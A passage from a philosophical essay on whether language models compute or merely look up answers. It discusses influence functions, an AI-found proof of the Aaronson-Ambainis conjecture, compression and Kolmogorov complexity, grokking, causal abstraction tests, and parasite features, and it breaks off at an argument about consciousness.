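The method itself may not be fully reliable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that earlier studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, never checked whether a document scores highly because of the relevant property or because of something that merely accompanies it. For example, a page about slopes might score highly partly because of its notation. Ruis and colleagues had shown that removing influential documents and retraining hurt a model's accuracy more than removing random ones, but only for data from a later stage of training.

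Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test on much smaller models. They trained one model on all the data and a second without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. If only the first model learned the property, they knew which sentences were responsible and could check whether influence functions found them. On average, the sentences the method picked out were relevant, but they didn't always have the property. The tracing results are therefore credible as a general picture but don't reliably explain any single answer.

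Researchers can also test generalization directly by removing data and retraining the model. In an experiment described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned to handle such phrases, apparently from related constructions. In another experiment, by Oba and colleagues, models learned to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect evidence. These tests take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical generalization with influence functions, needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to confirm its results by retraining.

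*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models first on abstract, structured data with no ordinary meaning, and then on language, code or mathematics. These models learned better from the later data than models that skipped the first stage. Stored entries from the abstract data would have been useless for predicting English, so the models must have carried over something more general.

### A proof that nobody had written

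In 2026 an AI system produced a proof that can't have been in its training data, because nobody had found one before. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports the proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If no term multiplies more than *d* inputs together and the value varies appreciably, then some single input must have a substantial effect on the value. The minimum size of this effect depends on *d* but not on the number of inputs. The proof shows that it is at least about 1/*d*⁶.

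Some mathematicians had built their whole research programs around the problem. They had proved many special cases, but a 2019 attempt at the full proof was wrong. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a successful proof, produced by its own research software and an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step, and human experts have also understood it.

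The system therefore didn't retrieve a finished proof, either exactly or by approximate matching. It also didn't find one by blind search, because a single page of 3,000 characters, chosen from 30 symbols, could be filled in about 10^4,431 ways.

We can infer much less from the proof about the mechanism that found it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into four main steps and relates each to existing mathematics, but every text consists of pieces that occurred before, if the pieces are small enough. The system may have retrieved many known techniques and used heuristics to decide which to combine. A proof checker can produce a reliable result from unreliable guesses by rejecting the bad ones. Lean certifies that the proof is correct, whatever process led to it. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the company's software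 contributed and how much the model did.

Later in November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson's post on the result, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), takes its sarcastic title from the paper by Bender and colleagues. These proofs refute the claim that a model is a parrot if that means it repeats long sequences it has stored. But any proof is compatible with the weaker claim that the model generates text one token at a time from learned probabilities.

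### Whose answer it is

Generalization can be evidence of how a system works, but it can't be what intelligence consists in. A straight line fitted to ten measurements can predict the eleventh, and nobody would call the line intelligent. Intelligence doesn't require a history of learning from examples either. If a cosmic accident produced an exact duplicate of Aunt Bertha, it would be strange to deny that the duplicate could think just because she had never learned anything. In a domain too large to store, generalization is strong evidence against pure lookup, but it doesn't distinguish a general algorithm from a good collection of heuristics.

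The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture bears most directly on Block's complaint that Blockhead displays only the intelligence of its programmers. Nobody had thought of the proof before, so the system can't have copied it from the mathematicians whose work it learned from, even if it used most of their methods. The credit belongs to some combination of the model, the software around it and the people who ran it.

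However, even an answer that is new to the world can be borrowed. The chess player Jones, who copies moves between two grandmasters, plays brilliant replies in positions that have never occurred before, because a grandmaster is working them out at the other board. One therefore has to rule out live sources of answers as well as stored ones. This is easy for the proof, since no mathematician had one to pass on.

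An answer can also belong to nobody else without being a sign of intelligence, as Block held of the replies in his accidental table.

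## Compression as the missing criterion

A network's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it to a stated accuracy. It depends only on the network as it is now, unlike generalization, which also depends on what the training data contained. An algorithm tends to have a much shorter description than a table of its answers. So the "richness" that Block couldn't define might be compression, and Blockhead might lack intelligence because its description is as long as the list of everything it can say.

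### Counting the bits

A full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. One line of the programming language Python generates the same table:

`[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113)for b in range(113)]`

The line has 50 characters, which is 400 bits at 8 bits per character.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity, since the program needs only an instruction to print 1s and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write in binary. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern a program could use to shorten them.

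These lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010, *Measuring universal intelligence*). A bigger difficulty is that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Researchers can only set upper limits on it by compressing the string. For example, a zip file and the software that unpacks it together make a program that outputs the original, so their combined length is an upper limit.

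By a raw count of bits, neural networks compress poorly. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters, or 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each, more than eighty times the length of the addition table. Even at the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could memorize the whole table nine times. The raw count is also the same before and after training, so it can't reflect what the network learned.

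DeMoss and colleagues start instead from the minimum description length principle, which favors the model with the smallest total:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

The addition network's training set contained 20 percent of the pairs, and the answers to these take about 17,400 bits to write out. A lookup table gives every answer but takes just as many bits, so it doesn't shorten the description. The line of Python also gives every answer and takes 400 bits. Making a model one bit longer shortens the total description only if it removes more than one bit from the description of the data given the model.

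### An extra requirement for the Turing test

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed making compression a condition of passing the test. They published a later version in 1998 as *A Non-Behavioural, Computational Extension to the Turing Test*. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, quote the condition that the machine must have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain" in addition to passing the test.

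Their reason is that inductive learning, inferring general theories from data, is perhaps the most important part of intelligence. People call Newton, Darwin and Einstein great minds mainly because of their theories. Dowe favors an account of induction in which the best theory is the one that gives the shortest message stating the theory and then the data encoded with it. The length of that message is the same sum as above. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the proposal was also meant to dispose of Searle's Chinese room, and that it treated inductive inference as necessary for intelligence but possibly not sufficient.

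The condition excludes Blockhead. It also gives up behaviorism, as the word "non-behavioural" in the title indicates. Dennett's 1978 amendment had already done so implicitly.

Sanghi and Dowe's own program illustrates why a short description isn't sufficient for intelligence. It has about 960 lines of code and averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. It looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applies a rule for that type. The researchers had to reformat most of the questions first, and the program can't hold a conversation. If brevity and good answers on a test were enough, it would be about as intelligent as an average person.

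### Compressible and compressed

Dennett later used compression to answer a different question, whether beliefs are real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with rectangles of 900 black and white dots. Giving the color of every dot takes 900 bits. Some rectangles alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, apart from a few random errors. Stating that rule and listing the errors takes fewer bits. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a list of nine errors takes about 90. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has found that description.

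He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of patterns on such a grid, using about 10^13 cells. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of steps, but it would be much easier to treat the pattern as a chess player and ask which move is best. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in this sense, because people who attribute beliefs to one another can predict behavior they could never predict from physics.

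This compresses an observer's description of what a system does, but doesn't require the system itself to be compact. Someone who knows Aunt Bertha's opinions could predict her replies and Blockhead's equally well, since the replies are the same. The 12,769-entry table likewise contains the pattern of addition, so it can be compressed, but the machine that uses it hasn't done so.

Kolmogorov complexity has the same limitation. If Blockhead's table could come from unrolling a model of Aunt Bertha's mind, as McDermott argued, its shortest description is hardly longer than that model, because the model and an instruction to unroll it fully describe the table. A trained network also has a short exact description. Computers generate the "random" starting values from a short formula, so anyone with the training program, the settings and the number of steps could recreate every parameter. For modular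 addition, this is true whether the network has only memorized its examples or has learned to add.

For Block's purposes, the measure therefore has to apply to a mechanism in the form in which it runs.

### Complexity during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues came close to doing this. When they compressed a network's parameters directly with bzip2, a common compression program, the compressed size barely changed during training, because most of the file was noise left over from the random starting values and the training process. They needed to discard the noise and keep what affects the network's answers, much as JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice.

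Their method works as follows:

1. Replace each layer with a simpler approximation that keeps only its strongest directions.
2. Round the remaining numbers.
3. Run the simplified network on the training data. Reject it if its loss differs from the original's by more than a fixed tolerance.
4. Compress the simplified network with bzip2 and record the file size.
5. Try other degrees of simplification and keep the smallest acceptable file.

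They applied this to networks that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113. The complexity rose while the networks memorized their training pairs, then fell as they began to get unseen pairs right. Networks trained without any pressure toward simplicity stayed complex and never generalized. The rise and fall also appeared with other tolerances, which matters because the usual one was loose. It let the loss change by 1, while guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of only 4.7.

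The measure has an advantage over those Nanda and colleagues used because it doesn't require researchers to know the algorithm first. For example, researchers at first missed the clean frequencies in networks trained on multiplication modulo 113, but the networks' complexity fell as it did for addition.

Part of the fall in complexity is unsurprising, since the training method penalized complexity directly. It added noise to the parameters so that they couldn't store fine detail, and it penalized layers that used many directions. But it did both from the start of training, and complexity still rose before it fell.

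The absolute sizes are less encouraging. DeMoss and colleagues report files 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. For the addition network, that would still leave roughly 200,000 bits, more than twice the length of the full table. None of the compressed networks was small enough to yield a mathematical guarantee of accuracy on unseen pairs. These sizes are only upper limits, and they can fall either because a network has become simpler or because its simplicity has become easier for this method to detect. The circle procedure has a far shorter description, consisting of a few formulas and five frequencies, but someone had to understand the network to write it. Each frequency is one of 56, so all five take about 29 bits.

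### Proofs that use the mechanism

Understanding a network can also shorten the proof that it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them, which takes about 2^47 operations. This treats the network like a lookup table, in which one correct entry is no evidence that the others are correct.

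The networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to. Suppose the input is (12, 40, 7, 25). The network's attention mixes information from the four numbers in a weighted average, so the 12 and the 7 together can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right on simpler inputs such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25), it is also right on the original. Gross and colleagues therefore had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, they could also handle many orderings at once.

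| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | about 2^21 | 70.2% at best |

The shortest proofs take about 2 million operations, an eighth of the number of entries in the full table. Their guarantees are weaker because a proof must assume the worst case for any part of the network it leaves out. Small errors in several parts could add up to a large one, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

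Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to addition modulo 59. By their standard, checking every input gives no understanding of the feed-forward layer, the part they studied. In their networks, attention averages the two numbers' positions on a circle, which gives half the angle the answer requires. The feed-forward layer then has to double that angle. The researchers found that each of its units computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the total area approximates an integral whose value depends on the doubled angle. One formula describes hundreds of units, and they could put an upper limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair.

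Proof length is a better guide to a network's mechanism than file size, because a short proof has to use some regularity in how the network works. But proof length also depends on what researchers understand, so a long proof may mean that the network is a lookup table or that nobody has found the regularity yet.

### Predicting text and compressing it

Language models are also connected to compression through their training. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help, as in Morris and colleagues' measure of memorization. That number of bits is the same quantity as the training loss, so *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes current training as maximizing compression.

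They tested how well different programs compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia and a gigabyte of small image patches. The figures give the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, counting the model's parameters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 | 53.4 |

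Decompressing the text requires the same model, so the compressed size should include the model's parameters. At two bytes each, Llama 2's parameters take up 14 gigabytes, so including them makes the compressed version of a one-gigabyte text far larger than the original. But a model's training data is much larger than a gigabyte. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention has about one bit of parameters for every 117 tokens of training text, so it could compress that text extremely well even with every parameter counted.

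The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, reduced them to 43.4 percent of their original size, while the image format PNG reduced them to 58.5 percent. Chinchilla also compressed recorded speech more than the audio format FLAC did. These figures don't include the size of Chinchilla's parameters, but they show that it can find patterns in data quite unlike most of its training text.

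Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed text compression as an alternative to the Turing test. His test measures how well a system predicts text, which is a behavior, and a big enough table of probabilities could do this perfectly. Dowe and Hajek instead require the system itself to be compact. A compression test measures this too only if it counts the bits for the model as well as those for the data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) accepts that, strictly, both should count, but measures only how well existing models compress new text.

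### Short descriptions without intelligence

Zipping a lookup table makes it shorter but no more intelligent. If Blockhead's conversations compressed as well as Wikipedia does with gzip, the table would shrink to a third of its size, but the machine would still look up every reply and would only have to unpack it before typing it.

The length of a compressed file can't be used to determine whether a machine adds or looks up answers, even if the compressor finds the rule behind the data and not just superficial patterns, as gzip does. In the addition table, the row for 0 runs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 112, and each later row is the one above it shifted by one place. A file could therefore hold just the first row, which takes about 770 bits, and an instruction for shifting it. One machine might use this file to unpack the whole table before anyone asks a question, then look up 100 + 50. Another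 might wait for the question, shift the first row by 100 places and read off the number in the column for 50. Their files are the same length, but only the second machine adds when someone asks it a question.

Description length orders the mechanisms between lookup and algorithm better. One range rule in a bag of heuristics covers many sums, so it replaces many table entries, but the bag still needs a separate rule for each region. A longer description doesn't always mean a worse mechanism, though. An Othello program with its loop written out as 960 local rules is longer than the version with the loop but takes exactly the same steps.

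Much of what people know can't be compressed. Who plays which sport is mostly arbitrary, so someone who learns the sports of a thousand more athletes needs more bits to store them. A criterion that rewarded only short descriptions would count this as a loss of intelligence. A fairer criterion would compare the length of a mechanism with the shortest possible description of the information it stores, but it would give a table of random labels a perfect score, because no shorter description exists.

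Most knowledge mixes rules and exceptions, like English plurals or Dennett's spoiled rectangles. In *Compression and intelligence*, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011) warn against a "naive view" that equates intelligence with compression. They prefer compression that uses two-part messages, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say separates regularities from exceptions. This refinement is sensible because it tests whether a system has found the regularities that exist without penalizing it for remembering the rest. However, it no longer gives a single number, and someone has to decide which facts are exceptions.

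### Counting time as well as length

The shortest program for a task may also be a blind search. A program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules of the game and an instruction to try every continuation to the end. It would be far shorter than any practical chess program, so a criterion based on length alone would rank it above every grandmaster, even though no computer could finish calculating its first move.

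A lookup table has the opposite fault. It is very long, but it needs hardly any computation to answer a question. It therefore seems natural to count time as well as length. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that does this:

Levin's complexity = length of the program in bits + log(number of steps it takes).

Levin's measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so even a very long running time adds few bits. A search that takes 10^100 steps adds only 332 bits, about as much as 42 characters of code. Suppose that a cleverer program finds the same move in a billion steps but is 400 bits longer. Its steps add 30 bits, so its total is 98 bits higher than the search's. The search therefore scores better on Levin's measure, even though it would never finish in practice. One could set a time limit instead, but Hernández-Orallo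 and Dowe point out that the limit would be arbitrary.

There may be no single correct way to weigh a program's length against the number of steps it takes to run. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that makes fewer errors but takes much more work. Both can get rich. Which pattern is better depends on how much errors cost and how much time there is to calculate. Still, compression has to take speed into account if it is to be a measure of intelligence. A limit on length would admit the blind chess program, but Newell and Simon's requirement that intelligence keep a search from growing exponentially rules it out.

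### A blurry JPEG

The writer Ted Chiang treated compression as a reason to doubt that language models understand anything. In a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. He argued that the model keeps an approximate copy of its training text and fills the gaps with plausible guesses, some of which are false. Because it can't quote exactly, it rephrases, and readers mistake the rephrasing for understanding. Chiang acknowledged that the best way to compress a million worked sums would be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, but he didn't think ChatGPT had done this.

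The comparison fits some of what models do, such as giving wrong answers about rare facts, but it fits the small addition networks badly. A JPEG can return only an approximation of the original picture, and a JPEG of one corner of a photograph doesn't contain the rest. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on 30 percent of the addition table and got the remaining 70 percent exactly right.

Compression may even be how a model comes to represent things. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which a model encounters under many descriptions in many languages. Connecting them all to one internal feature helps the model predict what follows, and researchers found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the phrase "the colored bridge in SF" and to pictures of the bridge. More generally, Beckmann and Queloz write that efficient compression requires a model's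 internal variables to correlate with the variables that produced the data. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, similarly proposes that people learn models of their surroundings by extracting real patterns from what they sense.

A skeptic can accept that the feature correlates with the bridge but deny that it is about the bridge, because any system that predicts complicated data well will contain something that correlates with the sources of that data. Beckmann and Queloz agree that correlation is not enough, and require the feature to play a causal role in what the model does. When researchers at Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum activation and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

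## Causal structure as the missing criterion

The Golden Gate Bridge feature matters because changing it changes what Claude writes. A lookup table for sums has no comparable state that represents part of a problem, such as the carry. Blockhead likewise has no thought about the judge's name that causes a later thought about it. Perhaps intelligence requires a particular causal structure, in which internal states represent parts of a problem and earlier states cause later ones.

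Block came close to this view in a footnote. He wrote that some simulators are not intelligent, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among human mental states. He also claimed there, without argument, that some other machines run by little men who shuffle symbols are intelligent. So he objected to the wrong causal relations, not to little men or symbols as such.

### Later thoughts and earlier ones

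Frank Jackson, who gave Blockhead its nickname, took up the problem in his essay *Block's Challenge* (1993) and again in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007), part of a textbook he wrote with David Braddon-Mitchell. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson extend Blockhead from an hour's conversation to a whole life. Their machine has a chip that lists everything that could affect the eyes, ears and skin of a man called Jones over 150 years, along with what Jones would do in response. It behaves exactly as Jones would in every possible situation, but they agree with Block that it has no intelligence.

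Their explanation is that intelligent thinking consists of trains of thought in which earlier thoughts cause later ones in the right way. Suppose a brain scientist uses a probe in your brain to cause the crucial thought in a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers. However brilliant the thought was, it would not be a sign of your intelligence, though it might be a sign of the scientist's.

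Blockhead's replies have the wrong causes too. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use the term "active node" for the point in the tree from which the machine will take its next response. Earlier events determine which node is active, but they have no effect on what that node contains, because the programmers filled it in beforehand. Similarly, a recipe for roast duck can send the cook to another recipe for the sauce without affecting what the sauce recipe says. A person's thoughts on Tuesday, by contrast, depend in many ways on their thoughts on Monday.

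Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. They conclude that Blockhead refutes only the version on which nothing matters except external inputs and outputs. On their own version, the ordinary idea of a belief includes its developing out of earlier beliefs, so Blockhead has no beliefs.

A language model's parameters, like Blockhead's stored responses, don't change during a conversation, but they are mostly instructions for computing the next state from earlier ones and only partly stored answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied 4 + 5 by 3 in a line of code, it had to compute an internal 9 before it could produce 27, rather than retrieve the 9 from a node that somebody had filled in for that line.

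The causal criterion doesn't restrict what the states are made of. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson accept this even for Block's example in which the people of China control a robot by telephoning one another, each doing the job of one neuron. Many readers feel this system has no mind. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that a microbe-sized creature traveling through a human brain would also see only a mass of simple signals and might wrongly conclude that nobody was thinking.

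They say it hardly matters whether citizens or a computer do the neurons' work. Yet Block suspects that a computer that simulates a person's neurons is unintelligent. Both sides appeal to causal relations but reach opposite conclusions about very similar machines. To settle such cases, one would need to say exactly when a state stands for something and when one causal structure mirrors another.

### Four conditions for a representation

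Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the thing.
- **Exploitability.** The system can use that information.
- **Behavior.** Using it enables the system to behave robustly toward the thing, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behavior.
- **Role.** The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior.

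Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

information = H(*X*) − H(*X* given *Y*),

where H is the average uncertainty in bits. In addition, for example, 45 percent of two-digit sums need a carry from the ones column. Someone who knows nothing about the numbers is therefore uncertain by 0.99 bits about whether there is a carry. In the school method, the carried 1 removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries 0.99 bits of information.

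Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because almost everything correlates with something. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about which inks the printer had in stock. Someone navigating with the map conditions their behavior on the streets, not the ink, so the map represents only the streets. If they used it to soak up spilled milk, it wouldn't be serving as a representation of either. The map can still represent the streets when navigation fails, because a traveler who always holds it upside down gets lost in a consistent way that the map explains.

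The carry in school addition meets all four conditions. It also meets a condition that Yetman doesn't list, which is that a state must be able to misrepresent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes this condition from earlier work by Harding. If someone changes the carry from 1 to 0 while the method is adding 47 + 38, the method gives 75 instead of 85. The state then wrongly indicates that 7 + 8 is less than 10, which explains the error.

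Blockhead may meet Yetman's conditions as well. Its active node carries information about the judge's name, and its replies depend on that node. If someone moves the machine from a branch where the judge is called Pradeep to an otherwise identical branch where he is called Michio, it will reliably answer "Michio" however he asks what his name is. Yetman wrote the conditions for language models, but they don't seem to exclude Blockhead.

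Blockhead has no separate state for the name. Its active node stands for the name, the topic, the judge's mood and everything else in the conversation at once. In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers made separate parts a requirement for carrying out a computation. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, he described a computation as a series of states, each with several components. He required a physical system to have a corresponding part for each component, with matching causal relations among the parts.

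### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction turns this requirement into an experiment. Take an algorithm for adding three numbers that first adds the first two, to get a partial sum, and then adds the third. To find out whether a network works this way, researchers use an interchange intervention:

1. They run the algorithm and the network on one input, such as (4, 5, 6). The algorithm's partial sum is 9 and its answer is 15.
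2. They run both on another input, such as (1, 2, 7). The partial sum is 3 and the answer is 10.
3. They return to the first input and replace the algorithm's partial sum, 9, with the 3 from the second. The algorithm now answers 3 + 6 = 9.
4. They do the same in the network. They choose the state that they think holds the partial sum, replace its value with the one from the second run, and let the network finish.
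5. They check whether the network also answers 9.

If the network still answers 15, the chosen state has no effect, like the idle unit that a probe can read. If it answers 10, the state carried the whole problem and not just the partial sum. A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the percentage of matches. This test is activation patching with a precise prediction, and the interventions on Othello-GPT's board followed similar logic.

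A table that answers in one step fails the causal criterion. Suppose it has 1,000 rows, one for each sequence of three digits. Its only state between the question and the answer is the row it has found. If researchers replace the row found for (4, 5, 6) with the row for (1, 2, 7), the table answers 10, whereas the algorithm predicts 9.

However, two smaller tables used in sequence can pass the test. The first has 100 entries and gives the sum of the first two digits. The second has 190 entries and gives the result of adding a third digit to that sum, which ranges from 0 to 18. The first table's output is a partial sum, and swapping it for another changes the final answer just as it would in the algorithm. The test therefore depends on how a system connects its steps, and a system that looks up the result of every step can still pass.

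Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a trained network that passed a test of this kind. In the task, which comes from psychology, a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but other primates have not. The obvious algorithm decides whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and compares the two results.

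Researchers found these intermediate results only after rotating the space of the network's activity, which means describing the activity along new directions that each combine many units. They couldn't find them in any set of individual units. Once researchers may redescribe a network before testing it, they need to decide which redescriptions to allow, even if rotation seems harmless.

### When the translation does the computing

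With no restrictions, even the one-step table can pass. Suppose it gives only the last digit of the sum of three digits, so its row for (4, 5, 6) contains 5. We can relabel each row with the last digit of its first two numbers' sum, followed by its first and third numbers, so (4, 5, 6) becomes (9, 4, 6). Every row gets a different label, so the labels lose no information.

The next step is to replace the partial sum in the label (9, 4, 6) with the one from the second input, (1, 2, 7), which is 3. The label becomes (3, 4, 6), which belongs to the row for (4, 9, 6), because 4 + 9 ends in 3. This row contains 9, the last digit of 19, which matches the algorithm's prediction of 3 + 6 = 9. The swap gives the predicted result for every pair of inputs, although the table still only looks up rows and whoever wrote the new labels did the addition.

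One could relabel Blockhead's nodes in the same way, so that one part of each label gives the judge's name and another gives the rest of the conversation. Changing the name from Pradeep to Michio would then move the machine to Michio's branch. If any translation is allowed, Blockhead has a separate state for the name, and the causal criterion no longer excludes it.

Philosophers had met this difficulty before. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if the mapping between physical states and computational states is loose enough, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Chalmers's separate components were one response. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result for neural networks, even when the test includes interventions. Any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, provided that:

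- there are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, as is the case for texts,
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer,
- some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output, and
- the network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

The first two conditions hold for the relabeled table as well, since each question leads to its own row.

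The proof shows only that a suitable translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program could find one. They used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate state, which records the order of the names. When the translation could bend and fold the space of activity, the match was perfect even for language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. When the translation could only rotate that space, the match in a trained model with 410 million parameters rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task.

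This suggests allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, which can turn or stretch the space but not fold it. The restriction excludes at least one kind of table, which has one unit per row and scores each answer by a weighted sum of the units. After a linear swap, each answer's score is a contribution from the first input plus a contribution from the second. Such scores can't give the right answers even when the partial sum and the third digit are limited to 0 and 5. The answer should then be 0 when the two digits are equal and 5 when they differ, but if separate contributions from the digits favor 5 in both unequal cases, they also favor it in at least one of the equal cases.

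However, allowing only linear translations would miss real structure in some networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store the order of symbols nonlinearly, in the size of the activity instead of its direction. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case, weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

Another restriction is to require that the translation work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translation on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that questions about which translations to allow are best explored through generalization and prediction. This seems the more promising approach, because a translation that supplies the answers itself can do so only for cases its makers have prepared. But it isn't a complete answer, because my relabeled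 table uses a simple rule for the labels that works for every input, and one still has to ask whether the table or the rule is producing the answers.

### A carry that the model doesn't use

Linear translations can also find states that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99 percent of two-digit sums right. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the model carries, replacing the carry in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

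Rotations couldn't produce this effect, but a slightly more flexible translation did. It rotated the activity, then stretched or slanted just two of the new directions, and it worked best in layer 20. Judged by interventions alone, the model seemed to carry.

Sutter and colleagues then deleted both directions, and the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting random pairs of directions left accuracy at 99.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence that the model hardly uses the two original directions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

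The translation had combined two directions that are unrelated in the model. Activity along one differs between sums with and without a carry, while a push along the other raises or lowers the answer by 10. As a result, activity along the first appeared to control the change of 10 in the answer. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. They could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition would require. The result fits the finding of Feucht and colleagues that the same model adds with groups of neurons arranged in circles, a method that needs no carry.

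To check that the problem is general, researchers invented a rule that no competent model follows: a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one. They still found a state in Pythia 1B where swapping the subject's gender changed which verb form the model favored.

A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence for an intermediate state. Researchers should also check that the network needs the state. The network that adds modulo 113 passes that check.

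With these safeguards, causal structure distinguishes a table from a procedure better than generalization or compression does. It depends on how a system works now, not on what its training data contained, and it stays the same when a table is zipped. A causal chain alone doesn't make a system a procedure, since the layers that recalled athletes' sports also formed one. Nor is having the causal structure of a procedure enough for intelligence, since a pocket calculator also has a state for the carry. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's proposal requires a whole system of beliefs that develop out of one another. A match with an algorithm for one task is at most evidence of a small piece of such a system.

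### The unfolding argument

Some scientists have proposed causal structure as the basis of consciousness. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or be in pain. It is a separate question from intelligence, because a system might be able to reason without experiencing anything. In the essay *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls language models intelligent in any colloquial sense but denies that they have experiences.

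Hoel's case starts from a criticism of integrated information theory. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. A recurrent network, in which activity can loop back to units it has already passed through, can have integrated information, but a feedforward network, in which activity moves only from input to output, has none.

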